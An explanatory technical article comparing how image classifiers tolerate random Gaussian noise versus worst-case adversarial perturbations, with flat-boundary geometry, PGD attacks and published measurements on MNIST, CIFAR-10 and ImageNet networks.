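# Robustness to random noise versus worst-case perturbations in neural networks

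## Random noise, worst-case perturbations and how tolerance to each is measured

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when its input changes slightly. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". The change to the input may be random noise, like the grain in a photograph taken in poor light, or a worst-case (or adversarial) perturbation, which someone has searched for because it makes the network fail. Many networks that tolerate a good deal of random noise fail under very small worst-case perturbations.

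### Images as points

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel for a grey picture and three for a colour one. Researchers usually scale each value to between 0 and 1, as Carlini and Wagner do in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). The length of the list is the input dimension, n. It is 784 for MNIST's grey handwritten digits (28 by 28 pixels), 3,072 for CIFAR-10's colour photographs (32 by 32 pixels), and well over 100,000 for ImageNet's photographs at the sizes networks usually take in.

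A picture described by n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. A perturbation is a step from one point to another. A classifier labels every point, which divides the space into regions, and the decision boundary is the surface where the label changes. The error set contains all the points that the classifier labels wrongly. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) denotes this set by E.

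That definition needs a correct label for every perturbed picture. Nobody has labelled those by hand, so Ford and colleagues assume that each picture keeps its original label. This is harmless for small changes but more of a convention under very heavy noise, because a digit that no human can read has no obvious correct label.

### A volume and a distance

Take a picture x₀ that the network classifies correctly, and add to each of its n values an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. This is Gaussian noise of scale σ. The noise error rate μ is the probability that the result lands in the error set:

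μ = P[x₀ + σz ∈ E], where z holds n independent standard normal numbers.

Geometrically μ is a volume. It is the share of the cloud of noisy pictures around x₀ that the error set takes up. The worst-case distance is the length of the shortest step from x₀ to any error at all:

d(x₀, E) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which x₀ + δ ∈ E.

The worst-case distance depends only on the nearest point of the error set, however little volume surrounds it. A thin spike of errors reaching almost to x₀ would leave μ practically unchanged but bring the worst-case distance close to zero. A noise error rate above zero does put a trivial upper bound on the worst-case distance, because a noisy image that the network gets wrong is itself an error at a known distance. That bound is the length of the noise vector, which is very large.

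μ is a probability and d is a length, so they can't be compared directly. The usual method is to fix an acceptable error rate and find how much noise it takes to reach it. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) find the radius of the largest sphere around the picture on which a random point changes the label with probability at most ε, and compare it with the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. They count any change of label, even if the original label was wrong. Ford and colleagues instead find the σ at which the error rate reaches 1%.

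Researchers often report worst-case robustness over a test set as the share of images with no error inside a fixed perturbation budget. The counterpart for random noise is probabilistic robustness, the probability that a prediction stays correct under perturbations drawn from a stated distribution. For Gaussian noise, this is 1 − μ. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, explains that worst-case robustness depends on whether any error exists near the input, while probabilistic robustness depends on the proportion of nearby inputs that are errors.

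### How long is a change?

Researchers often measure the size of a perturbation with one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. If pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1 and one pixel of a greyscale picture goes from black to white, both norms equal 1. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture change by 0.01, the ℓ∞ norm is 0.01 and the ℓ2 norm is 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.55. Carlini and Wagner caution that no norm perfectly measures how similar two pictures look to a person.

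Gaussian noise has a nearly fixed ℓ2 length. Each squared change averages σ², so the sum of n of them averages nσ², and the typical length is about σ√n. With thousands of independent terms, the large and small ones offset each other, so the length varies by only about 0.7σ from draw to draw, whatever n is. For σ = 0.1 and n = 3,072, the length is typically 5.54, give or take 0.07. The noisy pictures therefore lie close to the surface of a sphere of radius σ√n around x₀, and practically none fall near the centre, even though the probability density is highest there.

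### Searching for an error

A gradient attack uses the network's loss, a number that grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label. The standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues studied at length in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, PGD works as follows.

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the picture.
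2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gives n numbers, one for each value of the picture, showing whether a small increase in that value would raise or lower the loss, and how fast.
3. Move every value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. If any value is now more than ε from its original, bring it back to the limit; this is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically some tens or hundreds of times, and check whether the label has changed.

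One round of PGD is xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))], where L is the loss, y the correct label and Π the projection. For the ℓ2 norm, the attacker follows the gradient rather than its signs and projects onto a ball. Ford and colleagues estimate the worst-case distance by running PGD and keeping the nearest error it finds.

A successful attack at distance 0.5 proves that the worst-case distance is 0.5 or less. If the attack fails, the worst-case distance could still be that small, because the loss surface of a neural network is irregular and the search may have stalled or reached only a local maximum. Attacks therefore give only an upper bound on the worst-case distance, and a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. Computing the exact distance is infeasible for networks of ordinary size because, as Ford and colleagues point out, it means solving an NP-hard problem, one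 for which nobody knows a generally fast method, for every test picture.

A weak attack can miss errors that lie close to an input, making a network look more robust than it is. This happened with defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. In early tests it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built three stronger attacks and found errors close to every picture they tried, on both defended and undefended networks.

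There is some evidence that good attacks now come close to the true minimum perturbation, at least on ordinary networks. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, although they accept that isolated worse points could still exist. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) gives a statistical estimate, called CLEVER, of the distance within which no error should lie. For most of the 100 pictures tested on three ImageNet networks, this estimate fell only slightly short of the distance that Carlini and Wagner's attack had reached, but it is not a proven lower bound.

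### Sampling the noise error rate

μ can be estimated without a search by drawing N noisy copies of the picture, counting the k copies that the network gets wrong, and reporting k/N. This estimate is unbiased whatever the shape of the error set, so its average over repeated draws is exactly μ. Its typical deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)/N), so with 1,000 copies and a true rate of 1%, the estimate is usually within about 0.3 percentage points of the truth. Sampling error can go in either direction and shrinks predictably as N grows, whereas an attack's error always goes in the same direction and its size can't be determined from the attack alone.

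Sampling can miss rare errors. If the true rate is one in a million, 1,000 copies will almost certainly contain no errors, and one can conclude only that μ is below roughly 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The estimate is also unbiased only for the noise distribution sampled, and the choice of distribution affects the result. In *PRBench*, a benchmark by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10 kept 76% of its correct answers under uniform noise of size 0.08 and 62% under Gaussian noise at the same setting. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) objects that all the leading formulations assume a predefined noise distribution, when in practice people rarely know the real one.

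### Training against each kind of change

Noise training means adding fresh random noise to the training pictures without changing their labels. Ford and colleagues draw the noise scale σ for each picture at random between zero and a fixed maximum, so the network trains on both nearly clean and very noisy pictures.

In adversarial training, a gradient attack searches for a change to a training picture, within the budget, that gives the current network a high loss. The developer then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the changed picture. Mądry and colleagues express this as a min-max problem, in which the weights minimise the average of the largest loss that any permitted change can produce. PGD approximates the inner maximum.

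### The first observation of the gap

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, trained several small networks on MNIST and searched for the smallest change to each picture that would give it a chosen wrong label. They minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label, adjusting the weight to find the smallest change that worked. They measured each change as its ℓ2 length divided by √n, where n is the number of pixels, which gives a typical change per pixel. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, this measure is σ, so the noise and the deliberate changes are on the same scale.

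| Model | Average size of searched-for change | Errors on pictures with that change | Errors under noise, σ = 0.1 | Errors under noise, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0.058 | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0.065 | 100% | 0% | 4.3% |
| Autoencoder with a classifier on top | 0.086 | 100% | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Linear classifier, light regularisation | 0.062 | 100% | 5.0% | 15.6% |

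For the network in the first row, changes averaging 0.058 per pixel caused it to misclassify every training image. Random noise nearly twice that size caused no errors, and noise about five times that size caused a 5% error rate. Multiplying the per-pixel values by √784 = 28 gives ℓ2 lengths of about 1.6 for the changes found by search and 8.4 for the larger noise.

Training on these pictures might have made the networks seem more tolerant of noise than they are. Szegedy and colleagues also tested networks on new pictures, using noise and searched-for changes of almost the same size. A network trained on half of the data misclassified 2% of clean test pictures. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.06 raised that to 2.2%, and searched-for changes averaging 0.062 raised it to 100%. A similar network trained on the other half of the data misclassified 5.9% of the pictures with searched-for changes, against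 2.1% of the clean ones. So the harmful changes are mostly specific to the network they were found for, though not entirely.

With noise of σ = 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, people could hardly read the digits, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. It got none right after changes of around 0.06 that were found by search. AlexNet, a much larger network for ImageNet photographs, labelled all 64 pictures "ostrich" after an average change of 0.0065 per value, which is less than two steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale.

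The MNIST networks were tiny by later standards and had no convolutional layers, which later dominated image recognition. But the search gave only upper estimates of the worst-case distance, so the true gap on those networks was at least as large as the measured one. The gap persists in the CIFAR-10 network from *PRBench*, which kept 97.6% of its correct answers under uniform noise of size 0.03 but had 0% accuracy under the strongest attacks.

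Szegedy and colleagues suggested that errors form "pockets" of extremely low probability, scattered so densely that one lies near almost every picture, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals. If they were right, the noise error rate would be nearly useless as a guide to the nearest error, because the pockets would take up almost no volume. The last row of the table casts doubt on this idea, because a linear classifier shows the gap too, although its flat boundaries leave no room for pockets. (It already misclassified 6.7% of the clean training pictures, so noise with σ = 0.1 added little or nothing.) *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) also drew attention to the gap in linear classifiers, and Fawzi and colleagues later proved that it grows in proportion to √n. With a flat boundary, the noise error rate determines the distance to the nearest error exactly. A trained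 network could in principle resemble either case, which leaves open how much one can infer about the distance to its nearest error from its noise error rate alone.

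## Calculations for a flat decision boundary

The gap between random noise and worst-case perturbations is easiest to calculate when the decision boundary is flat. Suppose x₀ is a correctly classified image, the boundary near it is a plane, and every point beyond the plane is an error. This half-space model describes a two-class linear classifier exactly and a neural network at best approximately. The shortest route to an error is the perpendicular from x₀ to the plane. Its length is the worst-case distance d, and its direction is the unit vector w.

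### Random directions

A step of length t in a direction v brings the picture closer to the plane by t × (v · w), where v · w is the component of v along w. This component is 1 if v points straight at the plane and 0 if v runs parallel to it. In n dimensions, the squares of v's components along n perpendicular axes add up to 1. If v is chosen at random, each square has the same average, which must be 1/n. The component along w is therefore typically about 1/√n in size, which is tiny when n is large, and half the time the step moves the picture away from the plane.

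For a CIFAR-10 image, n = 3,072 and 1/√n is about 0.018. Each unit moved in a random direction brings the image only about 0.018 units closer to the boundary, so crossing it takes a step of around 55 × d. In general, the required step is on the order of √n × d.

In a toy problem that Fawzi and colleagues set up in 2015, each picture contains one vertical or one horizontal line, and the pictures with vertical lines are very slightly brighter overall. A linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly by adding up the pixels and ignoring the lines. In a picture of 2,500 pixels, with the brightness difference they chose, lowering every pixel by 0.002 is enough to change the label, and the ℓ2 length of that change is 0.1. These small changes add up because they all lower the total, whereas random changes of the same size mostly cancel, leaving a total that grows with √n instead of n,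 where n is the number of pixels.

For any linear classifier with two classes, they proved upper and lower limits on the gap. Let p be an acceptable probability of a changed label, below 1/12. The radius at which random noise reaches that probability, averaged over the data, is between √n/√(2 ln(2/p)) and √n/√(1 − 12p) times the average worst-case distance. With p = 1%, the range is 0.31√n to 1.07√n. For the pictures with 2,500 pixels, the noise must on average be at least 15 times as long as the worst-case perturbation.

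### From a noise error rate to a distance

With Gaussian noise the calculation is exact. Only the part of the noise that points along w can carry the picture over the plane. The component of the noise σz along w is σ(w · z), a weighted sum of n independent normal numbers. Such a sum is itself normal. Because the squares of the weights add up to 1, w · z has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whatever n is. Write g for it. The noisy picture is an error when σg is at least d, so

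μ = P[σg ≥ d] = P[g ≤ −d/σ] = Φ(−d/σ).

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is at most t, or in symbols

Φ(t) = (1/√(2π)) ∫ exp(−x²/2) dx, with x running from −∞ to t.

Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability back into the corresponding t. Solving for d gives the half-space formula:

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The minus sign is there because Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative for any error rate below one half.

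Ford and colleagues consider a noise error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is at distance 0.23. This distance is the same for any number of dimensions n, but the typical length of the noise grows with n and is about σ√n. In three dimensions, that length is 0.17, so the nearest error is further away than most of the noisy points. With n = 3,072, it is 5.54, so a typical noisy image is about 24 times as far away as the nearest error.

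They explain the difference by imagining a plane that slices a sphere. Because the noisy pictures lie close to a sphere around x₀, the noise error rate is roughly the share of the sphere's surface that the plane cuts off. In three dimensions, the plane has to pass 98% of the way out from the centre to cut off 1% of the surface. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies close to any given equator, so a plane only 4% of the way out cuts off 1%.

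The formula also implies that lowering the noise error rate does little to move the nearest error farther away. Here is the same calculation for other error rates, again with σ = 0.1 and n = 3,072.

| Noise error rate | Distance to the nearest error | Typical noise length divided by that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 43 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 18 |
| One in a million | 0.48 | 12 |
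| One in a billion | 0.60 | 9 |

Going from 1% to one in a million is a ten-thousandfold improvement in the error rate, and it only about doubles the distance.

Measurements of a linear classifier in the 2015 paper agree with the half-space formula. Fawzi and colleagues trained the classifier to tell handwritten fours from fives. They measured an average worst-case distance of 0.08 and an average noise radius of 0.97 at a 1% rate of changed labels, a ratio of about 12. For n = 784, the formula predicts √784/2.33, or about 12.

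Most classifiers have more than two classes, so a picture may have several boundaries around it. Noise can cross any of them, but only the nearest one sets the worst-case distance. If all the boundaries are flat, the formula can therefore underestimate that distance but not overestimate it. If nine boundaries surrounded a picture at equal distances in perpendicular directions, each would account for only about a ninth of a 1% error rate, and the distance in the example would be 0.31, not 0.23.

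### Noise that favours some directions

The factor √n depends on noise that spreads evenly over all directions. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, work out what happens otherwise. For Gaussian noise they allow an arbitrary covariance matrix Σ, which records how strongly each input value varies and how the values vary together, and they fix the total variance at 1. For a flat boundary the ratio of tolerated noise to worst-case distance is then, up to constants that depend only on the acceptable error rate,

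1/√(wᵀΣw).

The quantity under the root is the variance of the noise along w, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Noise spread evenly across all n dimensions has 1/n of its variance along w, so the ratio is √n. Noise that varied only along w would give a ratio of 1.

The same calculation can be done for noise that changes every input value independently by up to a fixed amount, compared with the worst-case perturbation in the ℓ∞ norm. The ratio is then the sum of the absolute entries of w, again up to constants. It reaches √n if the classifier gives every input value the same weight, and it is about 0.8√n for a typical randomly chosen w. But if the classifier uses only one pixel, the ratio is 1, however many pixels the image has. Under this measure, a large gap requires both a high-dimensional input and a classifier that depends on many of the input values.

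### Searching within a random subspace

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) defines semi-random noise as the smallest perturbation that causes an error when an attacker can combine m randomly drawn directions in any proportions. With m = 1 the attacker can move only along a single random line, and with m = n the search covers the whole space and finds the worst-case perturbation.

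For a flat boundary, the best the attacker can do is to follow the shadow that w casts on the m-dimensional subspace. The squared length of the shadow is a sum of m squared components, each averaging 1/n, so its length is about √(m/n). The smallest semi-random perturbation therefore has length

√(n/m) × d.

With m = 1, the required change is √n × d, as for any single random direction. With m = n/100, it is only 10 × d, even though the attacker has given up 99% of the dimensions and the remaining directions are drawn at random without regard to the classifier. This is because reducing the number of dimensions a hundredfold increases the required change only by a factor of √100. On a CIFAR-10 picture, m = n/100 means about 31 directions. In Ford and colleagues' example, searching among them reduces the required change to a length of about 2.3, compared with around 13 for a single random direction.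 The reduction is larger for ImageNet photographs, where the factor for a single random direction is close to 400 and the factor for m = n/100 is still ten. The 2016 paper points out that a change ten times the worst case may still be invisible in a complex picture.

Luck in the draw matters less as m grows. For a single flat boundary and any small probability p, the perturbation's length lies between √ζ₁ and √ζ₂ times √(n/m) × d, with probability at least 1 − 2p, where

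ζ₁ = 1/(1 + 2√(ln(1/p)/m) + 2 ln(1/p)/m),

ζ₂ = 1/max(p^(2/m)/e, 1 − √(2(1 − p^(2/m)))).

Neither constant depends on n. With p = 0.05 and m of 250 or more, both lie between 0.8 and 1.3, so the √(n/m) rule is accurate to within about 15%. With m = 31 the guarantee is looser, and a distance predicted to be 10 times the worst case could be anywhere from 7 to 16 times. With m = 1 the range is 0.3 to 33 times √n × d. Most of that width is unavoidable because some random lines run almost parallel to the boundary, and for about one line in twenty the distance to the crossing is more than 16 times √n × d.

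### How much curvature the result can bear

The same paper extends the result to boundaries that curve very little. Curvature is measured using the largest ball that touches the boundary between two classes at a given point without crossing it. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest such radius across all points and both sides of the boundary, so a plane has κ = 0 and a sphere of radius R has κ = 1/R.

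The condition is

κ × d ≤ (0.2/ζ₂) × (m/n).

If the boundary's smallest radius of curvature is at least 5ζ₂ × (n/m) times the worst-case distance d, the smallest semi-random perturbation still has length √(n/m) × d, to within the constants above and a further factor between 0.875 and 1.45.

The condition contains m/n because a random step moves a long way parallel to the boundary. To get a distance d closer to the boundary, the step moves a distance s of about √(n/m) × d parallel to it. Over that distance, a surface with radius of curvature R departs from its tangent plane by about s²/(2R), or (n/m) × d²/(2R). This departure is small compared with d only if d/R is small compared with m/n. The worst-case perturbation does not move sideways in this way, so the curvature hardly affects it.

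Curvature can make the half-space formula wrong in either direction. Suppose that n = 3,072 and that the errors near a picture form a ball whose radius is ten times the worst-case distance d. The boundary curves away from the picture, and a random line almost certainly misses the ball, since hitting it would take a component along w of at least 0.42, where 0.018 is typical. The noise error rate would be practically zero at every scale, so the formula would put the nearest error much too far away. Now suppose that the ball is the correctly classified region and that the picture sits just inside its surface, at distance d. The boundary curves towards the picture, and a random step crosses it after only about 4.4d, compared with 55d for a flat boundary, so the formula would put the nearest error much too close.

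How strict the condition is depends heavily on m. With m = n/100 and ζ₂ near 1, the radius of curvature must be 500 times the worst-case distance. For a single random direction on a CIFAR-10 picture, with p = 0.05, it must be more than 16 million times that distance, so the theorem covers little there beyond practically flat boundaries. The condition is only sufficient, however, and one sharp bend anywhere on the boundary between two classes violates it, even a bend that no perturbation of the picture would reach. Sharp corners where the boundaries of different pairs of classes meet do not violate it, because the condition applies to each pair separately and ignores classes whose boundary is far away.

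Franceschi and colleagues replace this condition with a looser one. Around the picture, the boundary must lie between two planes parallel to the boundary's tangent at the nearest error, at distances (1 − γ)d and (1 + γ)d from the picture. It may bend or have kinks between the planes, which suits networks built from piecewise linear functions. The lower limit on tolerated noise then shrinks only by a factor of 1 − γ. Mathematics alone cannot establish that trained networks meet either paper's condition, so this has to be measured.

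### Noise of a fixed length

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, use the flat boundary to argue that random noise is a poor way to look for errors. They write ε for the worst-case distance and draw noisy points uniformly from a ball of radius δ around the picture, with δ at least ε. The probability that a noisy point lies beyond the boundary is at most

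½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

This is because the cap that the plane cuts off the ball fits inside half of a smaller ball of radius √(δ² − ε²). In n dimensions, volume is proportional to the n-th power of the radius, so the smaller ball has (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2) times the volume of the larger one.

For n = 3,072 and noise up to ten times as long as the worst-case perturbation, ε²/δ² is 0.01 and the bound is ½ × 0.99^1,536, or about one in ten million. For noise up to five times as long, the bound is about 3 in 10²⁸. In either case, a tester who drew a thousand noisy copies would almost certainly see no errors and might conclude that the picture was safe.

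This result rests on the same geometry as the work of Ford and colleagues, who treat errors in noise as a sign that worst-case errors are near. For their example, with ε = 0.23 and δ = 5.54, the bound is 3.3%, which is consistent with the 1% they started from. The two results can seem to contradict each other because they hold different things fixed. Errors become exponentially rare as n grows if the noise stays at a constant multiple of the worst-case distance, but if the noise per pixel stays constant, its length grows with √n and the error rate doesn't depend on n. Sutton and colleagues caution that perturbations with a fixed ℓ∞ norm get longer as the dimension rises, which affects their conclusion.

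The bound rules out finding the nearest error by sampling noise about as long as the distance to that error. A tester can still raise σ until errors become common, then use the half-space formula to estimate the distance. This takes little computation, but it relies on the boundary staying nearly flat from the nearest error out to the noisy pictures, which in Ford and colleagues' example lie at 24 times the worst-case distance.

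### Whole datasets, with and without a margin

Sutton and colleagues then draw the data, which were fixed until now, at random from two balls of radius 1 whose centres are 2ε apart. The classifier's boundary is the plane halfway between the centres. Suppose ε = 0.05 and n = 10,000, with points uniform in each ball. Although the centres are close together relative to the radius, few points fall on the wrong side of the boundary, because in so many dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre. By their theorems, the classifier mislabels at most about two points in a million, and a perturbation of length 0.1 can cause an error on all but about two in a million. Yet random perturbations drawn from a ball of radius 0.25 cause errors at most 0.03% of the time. A flat boundary can therefore combine accuracy, vulnerability to worst-case perturbations and tolerance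 of random noise.

In this model, a gradient attack finds the best direction immediately, since the gradient points straight at the plane. A perturbation that pushes one point far enough past the boundary also moves most other points of the same class across it. Sutton and colleagues prove more general versions of these results for other data distributions and for boundaries that vary around a plane with limited steepness.

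Sutton and colleagues then change one feature, so that each class fills half a ball, with the flat faces of the two halves facing each other across a gap of 2ε and the boundary midway between them. If ε > 0, errors under noise of a fixed length still become exponentially rare as n grows. If ε = 0, the faces touch, and the typical distance from a data point to the boundary shrinks towards zero as n grows, because most of a half-ball's volume lies ever closer to its flat face. They prove that the probability of an error under random noise then stays above a fixed positive value however large n becomes, and in their simulations it barely changes with dimension.

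When the dimension n is large, a point's distance from the flat boundary behaves like |g|/√n, where g is a standard normal number. If the noise has δ times the radius of the data, its component towards the boundary behaves like δh/√n, where h is another standard normal number. Noise causes an error when δh exceeds |g|. The factor √n cancels, so the probability of error does not depend on the dimension. It is arctan(δ)/π, which is 25% for noise with the same radius as the data and about 3% for noise with a tenth of that radius.

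Sutton and colleagues describe this as the discrepancy between random and adversarial perturbations disappearing, and they conclude that a margin between the data and the boundary prevents random tests from revealing the vulnerability. For each individual point, though, a random step must still be about √n times as long as the worst-case step to cross the boundary. Noise of ordinary length is now enough to cross because the worst-case distance has fallen to around 1/√n.

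## Measurements on trained image classifiers

Researchers can test the predictions of the flat-boundary formulas by measuring the same trained network's tolerance to random noise and to worst-case perturbations. Most of the networks they have tested are now historical. LeNet, a small convolutional network, dates from the 1990s, and the VGG, Inception and ResNet families date from the mid-2010s. The newest is ViT-B, a transformer from 2020.

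### Searches within random subspaces

If the decision boundary is flat, an attacker confined to m random directions out of n needs a perturbation √(n/m) times as long as the worst-case one. In 2016 Fawzi and colleagues tested this rule on four networks. For each of 1,000 pictures, they looked for the smallest perturbation that changed the label, first within a random subspace and then in the whole input space. Their search resembled DeepFool, an attack that treats the boundary as a plane, steps to it and repeats from the new point. They divided the length of the smallest perturbation they could find in the subspace by the length of the smallest they could find in the whole space, then divided that ratio by √(n/m), so a result of 1 means the rule holds exactly.

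| Network and data | m = n/4 | m = n/36 | m = n/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

The averages are all within 10% of the rule's prediction. The standard deviations, shown after the ± signs, partly reflect chance in the random draw. On MNIST, m = n/100 leaves about eight directions, and a perfectly flat boundary would give an average of about 1.11 with a standard deviation of about 0.33, close to what Fawzi and colleagues measured. On ImageNet, the same fraction leaves about 1,500 directions, and chance would produce a standard deviation of only 0.02. Most of the spread there must come from small differences between pictures or from imperfections in the search.

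The same kind of search finds both the subspace length and the whole-space length. If it overestimated both by the same factor, their ratio would not change, so the table is better evidence for the rule than for the distances themselves.

The table also stops at m = n/100. For a single random direction (m = 1), the paper gives only an illustration. VGG-F correctly labels a photograph "cauliflower", and three perturbations each change the label to "artichoke". The random noise is plainly visible, but the perturbation built from ten random directions is much less visible.

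Another demonstration restricted the perturbation to combinations of pictures of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes, with n/m equal to 228. One faint combination made the network classify the photograph as a pineapple, although the altered photograph looked the same as the original. Under the flat-boundary rule, such a perturbation would be about 15 times as long as the worst-case one.

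### Distances predicted from noise error rates

Ford and colleagues used noise in all n dimensions, which comes closer to the missing m = 1 case. For each test image, they measured the noise scale σ that gives a 1% error rate, then compared the distance to the nearest error PGD found with the half-space prediction of 2.33σ. They tested three CIFAR-10 networks (one each with ordinary, noise and adversarial training) and two Inception v3 networks on ImageNet, one of them trained on noise.

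The medians of groups of 50 pictures mostly fell close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network deviated from it the most, with errors further away than the formula predicts. This is a severe test of flatness, especially on ImageNet, where noisy pictures at a 1% error rate lie about 170 times as far from the clean picture as the predicted nearest error.

Ford and colleagues present the comparison only as plots and don't report the typical deviation. A median over 50 pictures can also hide large differences between individual ones. They limited PGD to perturbations of length 1, so the plots cut off longer distances at 1. The formula predicts a distance above 1 for any picture that tolerates σ above 0.43, and the plots can't confirm those predictions.

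Individual pictures show more scatter. For one CIFAR-10 picture, noise with σ = 0.05 caused errors about 1.7% of the time, which implies an error at a distance of 0.11, and PGD found one at 0.12. For another, at σ = 0.04, PGD found an error at 0.159. Ford and colleagues predict 0.081 for this picture, but the error rate they report, 0.21%, implies 0.115. (A rate of 2.1% would give 0.081.) Both values are shorter than the distance PGD found, by factors of about 2 and 1.4 respectively.

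Ford and colleagues' ImageNet example, a photograph of a panda, is harder to reconcile with the formula. At σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle", so the formula predicts that the nearest image with that label is about 0.25 away. PGD found one at 0.189. A PGD search for any wrong label found an "indri" (a kind of lemur) only 0.024 away. If the boundary with "indri" were also flat, about 38% of the noisy copies should have received that label. They do not report how many did, so it's unclear whether the formula failed here or whether this picture had a high overall error rate.

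### Slices through image space

Ford and colleagues plotted the boundary by colouring the plane through three points (the original image, an error found with noise and an error found with PGD) according to the network's labels. In the slices they highlight, the boundary looks almost straight, and the two errors lie in the same connected region.

Such a slice shows two dimensions out of thousands, and its appearance depends on which points define it. In a plane drawn through the picture and two noise errors, without the PGD error, the boundary did not seem to come near the picture. A flat boundary should produce this result, because the two noise directions point only slightly towards it, so the nearest error in their plane would be roughly 15 times as far from the picture as the PGD error.

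In another test, the average of many misclassified noisy copies of one picture was only 0.33 from the original, compared with about 2.8 for a single noisy copy. The network still misclassified the average, though with just 55% confidence. Averaging cancels the components of the noise that run parallel to the decision boundary and preserves the component that crosses it. If the errors fill a half-space, any average of them is also an error. If they were in small scattered pockets, the average would usually be classified correctly.

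Fawzi and colleagues had drawn similar slices for three classifiers, using the worst-case direction and one random direction. The boundaries curved very little except at the corners where the regions of different classes meet. For one classifier, they estimated the curvature of the drawn lines and found it small enough to satisfy their theorem's condition with m = n/1,000. But the condition depends on the sharpest bend anywhere on the boundary, which they acknowledge is difficult to estimate in so many dimensions.

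### Random draws at multiples of an attack's length

Sutton and colleagues ran the attack first, then scaled the noise to match it. For CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grayscale images of clothing) and a set of German traffic signs, they trained a separate convolutional network to distinguish each pair of classes. Their attack computed the gradient once, at the original image, and tried 256 evenly spaced perturbation lengths from 0 to 5 along it. On CIFAR-10, the average length of a successful attack ranged from 0.35 to 1.47 depending on the pair of classes.

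Whenever the attack succeeded, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a fixed multiple of the length of the attack's perturbation. They counted an image as failing if any of the 2,000 caused an error. For ImageNet, they used two pretrained 1,000-class networks and a sample of 20,480 images.

The first three rows of the table show medians over several pairs of classes, and all rates are for test images. The last column shows the failures that a flat boundary at the attack's distance would produce.

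| Data | n | Attack succeeded | Noise failures at 2× | At 5× | At 10× | Flat boundary at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% | below 0.02% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% | above 99% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% | below 0.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | not measured | not measured | 2.5% | practically 0 |
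| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 150,528 | 97.07% | not measured | not measured | 1.4% | practically 0 |

Trying 2,000 random perturbations, each twice as long as the adversarial one, almost never produced an error. On ImageNet, even random perturbations ten times as long nearly always failed to produce one.

Yet on CIFAR-10 the noise caused far more errors than a flat decision boundary would allow. When the noise is ten times as long as the attack, a flat boundary allows at most about one error in 10 million draws, so 2,000 draws per picture should cause an error on at most about one picture in 5,000. They caused errors on two in five, about 2,000 times as many.

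### Curvature or a missed error?

One possible cause of the 40% failure rate on CIFAR-10 is that the boundary curves towards the picture. The curve could be very gentle, since a radius of curvature of about 130 times the worst-case distance would be enough to explain that rate.

The other possibility is that the attack missed nearer errors and so overestimated the worst-case distances. If the boundary were flat, overestimating every distance by a factor of about 1.6 would produce the observed 40%. The factor would have to be about 2.6 to explain the failures at five times the attack's length and 5.8 to explain those at twice its length, so it would have to vary from picture to picture. All three rates would follow if the factor exceeded 1.6 for about 40% of the pictures, 3.3 for about 3% and 8 for about 0.2%. On ImageNet, around 2% of pictures would need a factor of 11 or more.

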